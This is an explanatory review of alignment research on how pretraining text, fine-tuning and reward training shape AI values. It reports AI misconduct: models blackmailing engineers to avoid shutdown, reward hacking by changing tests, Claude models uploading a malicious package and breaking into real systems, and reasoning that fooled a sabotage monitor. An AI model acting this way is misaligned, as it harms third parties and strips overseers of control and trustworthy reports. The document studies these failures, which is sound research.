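Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. Their training data differed in its content about AI. Two models got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose either well or badly.

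The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The misaligned option always offered the AI some advantage, such as more power or a better chance of survival. Before post-training, the models chose it this often:

| Pretraining text | Questions that the invented documents covered | Other questions |
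|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good stories helped just as much on questions they did not cover, so the model had not simply memorised answers. The bad stories made no difference on those questions.

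All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. The model trained with the bad stories now also did better than the one trained with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

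OpenAI tried the same documents on a more capable model, similar to its o4-mini, and reported the results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Researchers added the documents during midtraining, between pretraining and post-training. One copy of the model was trained on about 340 million tokens of good stories, another on as many tokens of bad stories, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

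On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than in the earlier study. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good stories and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well on all but two tests, and the copy trained on bad stories did better on one of those two. When the models worked as agents, for example on programming problems they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

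The type of test explains much of the difference between the studies, because OpenAI's copies differed on one kind of test but not on another. A model can learn from the stories which of two options a fictional AI picks without changing how it approaches a programming task. The extra reasoning training probably mattered too, since OpenAI found that the effect of the bad stories tended to fade during it. The more capable model also made good choices more often to begin with, so there was less room for the stories to improve them.

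The timing of the stories in training is a weaker explanation. When Tice and colleagues added good stories only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the finished model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the stories were included throughout. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that its models may have recognised some situations as tests.

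Timing mattered more in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, where Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each reflection assessed its document against a written list of principles. Some models were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and others only at the end. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, only the models trained on reflections from the start chose better than ordinary models. They outperformed the models given reflections only at the end by about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points at 3 billion, though the larger model was also trained on five times as much text. These models are small, but the increase suggests that small experiments could underestimate the effect of early text.

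### Teaching a model the reasons for its behaviour

AI companies write specifications that describe how their models should behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model, each on documents about a different specification. Both specifications said that the model prefers certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained this by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

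The conversations were compatible with either value, so the earlier documents determined which one the model learned. Similarly, reward does not distinguish between Yudkowsky's goals U and V, but the text a model was trained on beforehand can make one of them much more likely.

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious case, in which a model runs a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Training on documents that explain why an AI should accept being replaced, followed by fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither step alone reduced them nearly as much.

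The documents had a large effect even though this was a realistic agent test. They gave reasons that dealt directly with the subject of the test, whereas OpenAI had used stories about many kinds of choices. Li and colleagues also followed the documents with examples of good behaviour and did no long reasoning training afterwards. Their method's advantage shrank with more fine-tuning data. On one model, fine-tuning alone did nearly as well at the largest scale when the examples included the reasoning behind each answer.

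Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found further evidence that including reasons in training examples helps. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of declining to do something unethical lowered its rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%.

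### What a few contrary examples can undo

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far. The test is set in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Under a Charter, the AI must choose among qualified crews by rules such as who has had the least work this year. A rival motive is to hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about AI dispatchers that follow the Charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the right crew under the Charter was also the cheapest.

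When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the assignments, or 2%, replaced by ones in which the AI broke the Charter by choosing the cheapest crew. After this, the model followed the Charter 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

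The other 8,028 assignments gave the Charter no support, which helps explain how so little training could outweigh 190 million tokens. Suppose a model gives the Charter's crew a probability of 0.9 and the cheapest crew 0.1. Its loss on each contrary assignment is −ln 0.1, about 2.3 nats, while a model with the probabilities reversed has a loss of about 0.1. The two models do equally well on all the other assignments, since both motives lead to the same crew. Every example that could distinguish the motives therefore favoured profit. When Baines and colleagues used equal numbers of examples favouring each motive, both motives weakened.

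After training on the contrary examples, the model still knew the Charter. It recited the rules and said it preferred them to profit about as often as before, so an interview would not have revealed the change. Researchers can thus measure the difference between knowing a value and holding it.

Human values might hold more firmly than the Charter's rules about imaginary ships. Promises, kindness and revenge appear in a huge variety of texts from the start of pretraining, whereas the Charter appeared in one late stage. But ordinary fine-tuning data may also contain unnoticed examples that contradict those values.

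### Whether models return to their pretrained tendencies

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model tends to keep what it learned from large collections of text and lose what it learned from small ones. They compare the collections to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weaker spring further. Roughly,

|D₁| · ΔKL₁ = |D₂| · ΔKL₂,

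where |D| is the size of a collection and ΔKL is the change in the model's divergence from it. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much text as safety training, a small disturbance would move the model 1,000 times as far from its safety training as from its pretraining.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The versions trained on the most safe answers behaved best at first but got worse fastest. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models nearing the tendencies they had from pretraining. The initial drop and later levelling-off were both more marked in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

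But the unsafe answers were also pushing the models toward bad behaviour, so the decline was not purely a return to earlier behaviour. Tice and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training their finished models on about 730 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programs, unrelated to AI's conduct. The models' misalignment rates stayed about where post-training had left them. This result may still be compatible with Ji's spring analogy, because post-training had used about four billion tokens and so should have acted as a fairly stiff spring.

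Other values are less stable under unrelated training. When Minder and colleagues trained their models on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of the models followed their principles less well, although those taught from the start still followed them best. Refusals weakened much more. On one test, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 20–60% of the time, up from about 2%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage. By contrast, *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning largely set a small model's stances on topics such as abortion, and that three methods of preference tuning then barely changed them.

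A model can also fall back on pretrained tendencies in situations that post-training never covered. Kutasov and colleagues think this is mainly why earlier Claude models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in a fictional test. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tool use. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the model were continuing a story about some other AI. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories of admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

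For value anchoring, a return to pretrained tendencies is desirable only if those tendencies are good. A model may be safe enough if it reverts to what people generally write about promises, but reverting may be riskier when someone tries to switch the model off, because much of what people have written about AIs in that situation is science fiction.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects, as in the earlier example of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that after training on about 6,000 examples of such code, a model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

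Early text seems to offer little protection against harmful training later. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one that had read good stories throughout pretraining.

This also does not look like a model returning to its earlier behavior, since people rarely answer an ordinary question by recommending a crime. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an account in which behaving badly in general is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than behaving badly on only one task. Under the persona account, this is because a model that already represents reckless characters can fit the new examples by moving toward one of them.

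Nadaf tested this on a model with 14 billion parameters:

1. The model read the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. The words were identical, so the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking.
2. Nadaf did this in four unrelated subjects. The main directions in which the activity differed overlapped by about 51% between subjects, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions.
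3. Removing these shared directions from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions changed nothing.
4. Adding the directions to the original model, with no harmful fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

The model therefore had something like a general representation of recklessness before the harmful training began. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards.

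The evidence has gaps. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal may have stopped the training from working at all, rather than only stopping the behaviour from generalising. Nadaf's model had already been through post-training, so the representation may not have come from human text. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than the same code presented as teaching material, although under the persona account it should have. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as still disputed, with other explanations based on the intentions implied by the data or on the training process itself.

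### Losing human habits

Most post-training is meant to make models more useful, and it can change how closely they resemble humans without making them malicious. Binz and colleagues measured a drift away from human responses in models trained to follow instructions, and the drift also appeared after other kinds of post-training. It averaged 0.14 standard deviations after training to reason and 0.07 after training to process images. The largest gaps were in experiments on language and reasoning.

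Binz and colleagues found that after post-training, models' most likely answer matched the most common human answer less often. Greater predictability alone would not explain this, because a model that was only more predictable than people should still favor the most common human answer. By contrast, the further training on human responses mentioned earlier moved a model 0.28 standard deviations toward people.

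These shifts are small for so much training, and they are changes in how closely the model resembles people in behaviour, not in values. A model that stops making a common reasoning error becomes less human but not necessarily less kind. Still, the result shows that a model can become less like people even when nobody is trying to change its character.

### Whether competence holds better

Domingues and colleagues measured values and competence in the same models. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and tested each for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, on subjects outside the training data. They also gave the models tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. These are the results for six of the models, averaged over the datasets:

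| Model | Shift toward misalignment (Δ) | Change in average test score | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | −6.7 points | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | −1.7 points | −11.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | +1.0 points | −26.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | +0.6 points | −12.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | +0.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | +0.2 points | −0.1 points |

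Training on the same questions with good answers produced almost no misalignment, so the bad answers were responsible. In most of the models, values changed a lot while test scores hardly changed, though many more of their open-ended answers became confused or rambling. The fine-tuning method could adjust only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual network, which may explain the model's stability.

Training toward better values also changed behavior more than ability. In Tice and colleagues' study, the good stories reduced misaligned choices after post-training from 34% to 9%, while the average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45%. Scores on two of the tests fell by 11 points, so the loss was not negligible. OpenAI's three copies performed about equally well on science and programming tests.

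Training that shifts a model's values usually leaves most of its competence intact. A model could therefore lose its good intentions and still be able to act effectively on bad ones, and ability tests would not reveal the change.

But these experiments do not show that values are inherently easier to change, because the training mainly targeted values. A fair comparison would target competence just as strongly, for example by training a model on wrong answers. Some of the harmful datasets came close to this by teaching false or incompetent answers. After such training, Llama-3.3-70B gave false answers to open questions much more often (a shift of 0.41), even on subjects outside the training data, but its test scores barely fell. It had apparently kept its knowledge but become less likely to answer truthfully.

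The amount of earlier training also differs. A model learns arithmetic and grammar from an enormous quantity of text, while developers often teach it how an AI should behave in one late stage. Baines and colleagues made a more even comparison using "Python 4", an imaginary programming language in which, for instance, every line ends in two semicolons. They taught models eight of its rules through documents, then fine-tuned the models on programs that demonstrated only four. The models got better at the four demonstrated rules and worse at the other four.

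In the shipping experiment, two of the Charter's seven clauses likewise appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning. The largest model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the Charter. So a newly learned skill that went unpractised held no better than a newly learned value, and may have held worse. But these coding rules are arbitrary conventions, and skills that connect to much else a model knows may hold better.

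None of these studies tested skill in a domain with little feedback. Researchers could do so by writing memoirs for an invented foreign ministry, in which experienced officials say that firmness deters aggression and that a country must keep its promises to weak allies. They would train a model on equal amounts of text about each belief, train it further on mathematics, and then measure how much its predictions about deterrence and its choices about promises had changed. If both changed by the same amount, skills in other domains probably hold up under further training because of practice and correction, which both of the ministry's beliefs lack.

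## What happens to the anchor when a system learns from its own results

In most of those experiments, researchers chose the examples that a model learned from. A model that learns from its own results tries something, gets a score and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well, even if no person would have done it. Developers have a standard method for keeping such a model close to its human-derived starting point, and they can calculate how strongly the method holds it there.

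### The price of leaving the starting point

Suppose a model gives an action y the probability p₀(y) before reward training and p(y) afterwards, and that the action earns a reward r(y). Developers can train the model to maximise

average reward − b · D(p‖p₀),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting point and b is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the probabilities that balance the two terms best. At that balance, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so r(y) − b ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] must be the same for every action. It follows that

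p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/b).

For example, suppose that programmers whose code fails a test fix the code 999 times in 1,000, and the other time change the test so that the code passes. A model that has learned from them starts with the same habits. Suppose also that changing the test earns one more unit of reward than fixing the code:

| Weight of the penalty (b) | Odds of changing the test are multiplied by | New probability of changing the test |
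|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

A model that always changed the test would incur a penalty of b · ln 1,000, which is about 3.5 units when b is 0.5 and 0.69 when b is 0.1. It would gain about one unit of reward, so cheating every time is worth the penalty when b is 0.1 but not when b is 0.5. Because the anchor's penalty is finite, a large enough reward can outweigh it. The penalty also grows slowly with rarity, and is only twice as large for something people do once in a million cases as for something they do once in a thousand.

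In practice, the penalty is often small or absent. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports a test on a small model in which removing the penalty hardly changed average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. The paper's method scored 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. That is a good reason to leave the penalty out, but accuracy on mathematics doesn't measure whether the model's other behavior has changed.

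Developers may also move the starting point. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes periodically replacing it with the current model, which prevents sudden changes but allows large gradual ones. If training reaches the best balance each time, every round multiplies the odds of changing the test by the same factor. Five rounds with b at 0.5 therefore have the same effect as one round with b at 0.1, after which the model changes the test 96% of the time.

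The starting point matters even without a penalty. In the theoretical analysis of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained without one settles on whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. Human habits therefore determine which of several equally effective methods the model uses, but they don't stop it from switching to a method that scores better. No program scores the results of diplomacy, so reward training doesn't directly push a model to change what it learned from diplomats. It could still do so indirectly, if habits from programming spread to diplomacy.

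### What an imitator cannot rule out

The penalty also measures distance from a model of people, not from people themselves. Cohen and colleagues show why this matters using an idealised imitator that considers every possible explanation of the behaviour in its data and gives simpler ones more weight. In a situation unlike any in that data, the imitator cannot determine what a person would do, so it must assign some probability to actions no person would take. Reward training can then make those actions more likely.

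The actions that earn the most reward may be among those an imitator is slowest to rule out. A learner that favours simple explanations gives weight to short instructions, such as "Do whatever maximises reward". Cohen and colleagues prove that once something unprecedented has happened, an agent can switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking while diverging from the imitator by only a limited amount. The limit depends on how hard the event and the goal are to describe, but not on how much human behaviour the imitator was trained on. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but extremely slowly.

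The proof concerns an ideal learner that nobody could build. To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with rewards and found that it exploited the base model's tendency to give simple behaviour some probability. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but they don't have a practical version yet.

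### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes doubts that any anchor made of human text will survive the training that superintelligence requires. His argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* starts from his claim, mentioned earlier, that an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating skilled people or by searching for whatever works. This leads to a dilemma:

1. If language models keep getting their ability mainly from people, they will never go far beyond what people know. Developers who want more will eventually build a different kind of system, which learns from results.
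2. If someone does get language models to go far beyond human knowledge, it will be by making them learn from results too, on a scale that leaves little of the human influence.
3. Either way, the most capable systems will do whatever works, including lying, unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

Byrnes expects a new kind of system rather than a modified language model, but thinks the danger is the same. His argument relies heavily on the claim that there are only two ways to achieve impressive things. When a commenter asked how he knew this, he said that if another approach looked promising, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. This is a reasonable guess about current research, but it only weakly supports a claim about everything developers might try.

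To show how the human influence would fade, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world to work in, and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity has in effect been through this experiment, since people in 30,000 BC had no textbooks and their descendants invented writing, mathematics and industry. Byrnes thinks models would have to keep changing their own weights to do as well, because a model cannot work with an entire new science that exists only in the text in front of it.

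There would then have to be a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If the models kept whatever seemed right to them, they would train on their own mistakes, grow more confident in them and make further mistakes based on them. Byrnes concludes that the selection has to depend on results. Over the centuries, ideas selected this way would make up more and more of the models' knowledge, until the influence of pretraining was "diluted away".

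The penalty formula behaves in a similar way. If developers reset the starting point after each of n rounds, then

ln p(y) = ln p₀(y) + n · r(y)/b + constant.

The human term stays the same size while the reward term grows with every round. But the reward term favours one action over another only if their rewards differ. Models in the box might therefore replace all of human physics but keep human table manners, which don't affect their reward. Honesty is less likely to survive than table manners, because it sometimes rules out an action that would have worked.

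### Whether a model can copy the process of learning

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that the models in the box cannot imitate how people learn. If they could imitate this as well as what people know, they might avoid this problem. Suppose that developers train a language model to predict another program's moves at every stage as that program learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice, and then freeze the language model's weights. To keep imitating the other program as it improves, the language model would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, what that program achieved by changing its weights a million times.

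Byrnes accepts that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could imitate how a person learns. For real models, he compares a man called Joe today with the same man after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. A model can imitate Joe at either time, but Byrnes thinks it cannot imitate the learning in between well enough to spend years developing a field that is absent from its training data.

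One commenter replied that a model could learn by writing notes to itself, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write useful ones. Byrnes doubts that notes would be enough. Linear algebra, for instance, consists of dozens of concepts that make sense only in terms of each other. A student gradually understands the textbook because her brain changes as she studies, whereas a model with fixed weights has to interpret the book and its own notes from scratch for every token it writes. Byrnes predicts that a model trained on text without any linear algebra could not build on the subject, even with several textbooks in front of it. Nobody had tested this when he wrote, but a sufficiently capable model trained only on text from before a cutoff date would make the test possible.

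The mathematical results of 2026 test Byrnes's claim that language models cannot go far beyond human knowledge. In March, he wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not come up with useful new concepts. In November, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had failed to prove, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. This result makes it hard to maintain that a system built on imitation must stay close to what people already know.

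Byrnes could reply that imitation did not produce these results alone. He had objected that an earlier system relied on a proof assistant to check which proofs were valid. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, attribute recent progress on such problems mainly to reinforcement learning, especially RLVR. The proofs may therefore be an early case of language models going beyond people by learning from results. That would count against his expectation that going beyond people takes a new kind of system, but not against his warning about ruthlessness. A proof can combine existing concepts in a new way, so the linear algebra experiment would still test something that the proofs do not.

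### Learning from results without becoming ruthless

People learn from results all their lives, yet most are not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain. He thinks there is probably some way to give an AI an equivalent, but that nobody knows how yet.

One commenter doubted that people needed anything so special. The commenter argued that people who only pretended to care about their friends would eventually be found out, so selection favoured those who really cared. Developers could apply similar pressure to an AI, since they can watch it much more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes replied that a very clever person who wanted only to have many grandchildren could also be kind whenever it helped, so selecting for results gives sincere kindness no advantage over a good enough pretence. He added that training an AI against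 signs of scheming in its internal activity might teach it to hide those signs.

His answer assumes a pretender who makes no mistakes. Current models make many, so honesty may well be easier for them to learn than pretending, as long as their overseers usually catch them. The assumption becomes more realistic as an AI gets better at predicting what its overseers will check.

A different reply is that an imitated character could steer its own later learning. People interpret their experiences in light of their existing values. An honest shopkeeper who profits from a mistake on a bill does not usually conclude that overcharging is good. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that a model with a good character could likewise check each new lesson against its values, while developers kept training that character alongside everything else. The commenter thought this would more likely than not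 produce "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence.

Byrnes objected that character training depends on human text for its effect. Training a model to describe itself as honest works because people who say they will be honest mostly are. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" went on to lie, the same training would produce a liar. The further a model moves from human text, the less developers can rely on such words to keep their meaning. A separate judge whose weights never changed would preserve the old meanings, but training a model hard to score well with that judge would push it toward answers that fool the judge.

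Neither side knows how much reward training it would take before a good character stopped guiding a model's behavior. Current models have had far less reward training than the models in the box would need, but enough to show some of the effects.

### Reward hacking and reckless tests

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as changing a test instead of fixing the code. Researchers can measure it by giving a model programming problems that have no honest solution. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of hacking on impossible problems:

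| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The more capable model hacked less often, so reward hacking does not simply increase with ability. But that model still hacked in a fifth of cases after being told not to. The summary includes no figure for human programmers, some of whom would presumably also cheat on a problem they could not solve.

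The most serious evidence comes from an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions were to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. The models were running without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

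In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 got an email address from a disposable provider, registered with the public library most people use to install Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.

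Anthropic doubts that this belief explains the model's behaviour. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to see that the systems were real. When the researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs of reality, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. (Those rates are hard to interpret, because models that called the simulation fake were right.)

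This behaviour resembles what Byrnes fears in one respect, because the model treated other people's property as a means to finish its task. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything, and another model ended its attack once it realised that its target was real. That model may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued when researchers replayed the same moment.

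It is also unclear how much reward training contributed. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to escape restricted test environments. In a simplified replay of an attack on the company Hugging Face, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. But Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, which did not become more common during reinforcement learning. Models may have learned some of it from human text, since people also talk themselves into believing what suits them and write down their excuses.

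Adding more training on good behaviour to the reinforcement learning made biased reasoning less common. This supports the commenter's view that character training should continue alongside everything else, at least for the amounts of reward training that models get today. Anthropic warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Byrnes said he would probably be confused if a model were not ruthless after so much RLVR that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. Readable reasoning is therefore a rough sign of how much human influence is left. It also helps people notice when a model is planning something harmful.

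Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR, unlike supervised fine-tuning, sets no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language. This is because supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching particular texts, whereas RLVR in their analysis scores only the final answer. They also prove that any limit on drift reduces the reward a model could earn. This second result is less alarming than it sounds, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that wrote ordinary English but never made human arithmetic mistakes would count as having drifted infinitely far.

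Their experiments are more informative about the reasoning itself. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, with either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning, then cut each solution off partway and had other models guess the final answer from the partial reasoning, without seeing the problem. Two of the models could solve hardly any problems before training, and their reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after fine-tuning. Copies of the same model from different RLVR runs also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than copies from different fine-tuning runs did, which suggests that each RLVR run had drifted in its own direction. The third model could already solve many of the problems, and its reasoning was about as readable after RLVR as after fine-tuning. If this holds for large models, language drifts most when a model has to discover something that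 its human-derived starting point did not supply.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models and found that some, including DeepSeek's R1, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a clear answer. Claude models' reasoning was easier to read. *The unintelligibility is ours* points out that OpenAI's o3, known for its strange reasoning, is an older model, and that newer ones reason this way less or not at all. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that people can monitor most leading reasoning models fairly well by reading their reasoning, much better than by watching only their actions and answers.

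But a model can reason in plain English and still mislead its readers. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated.
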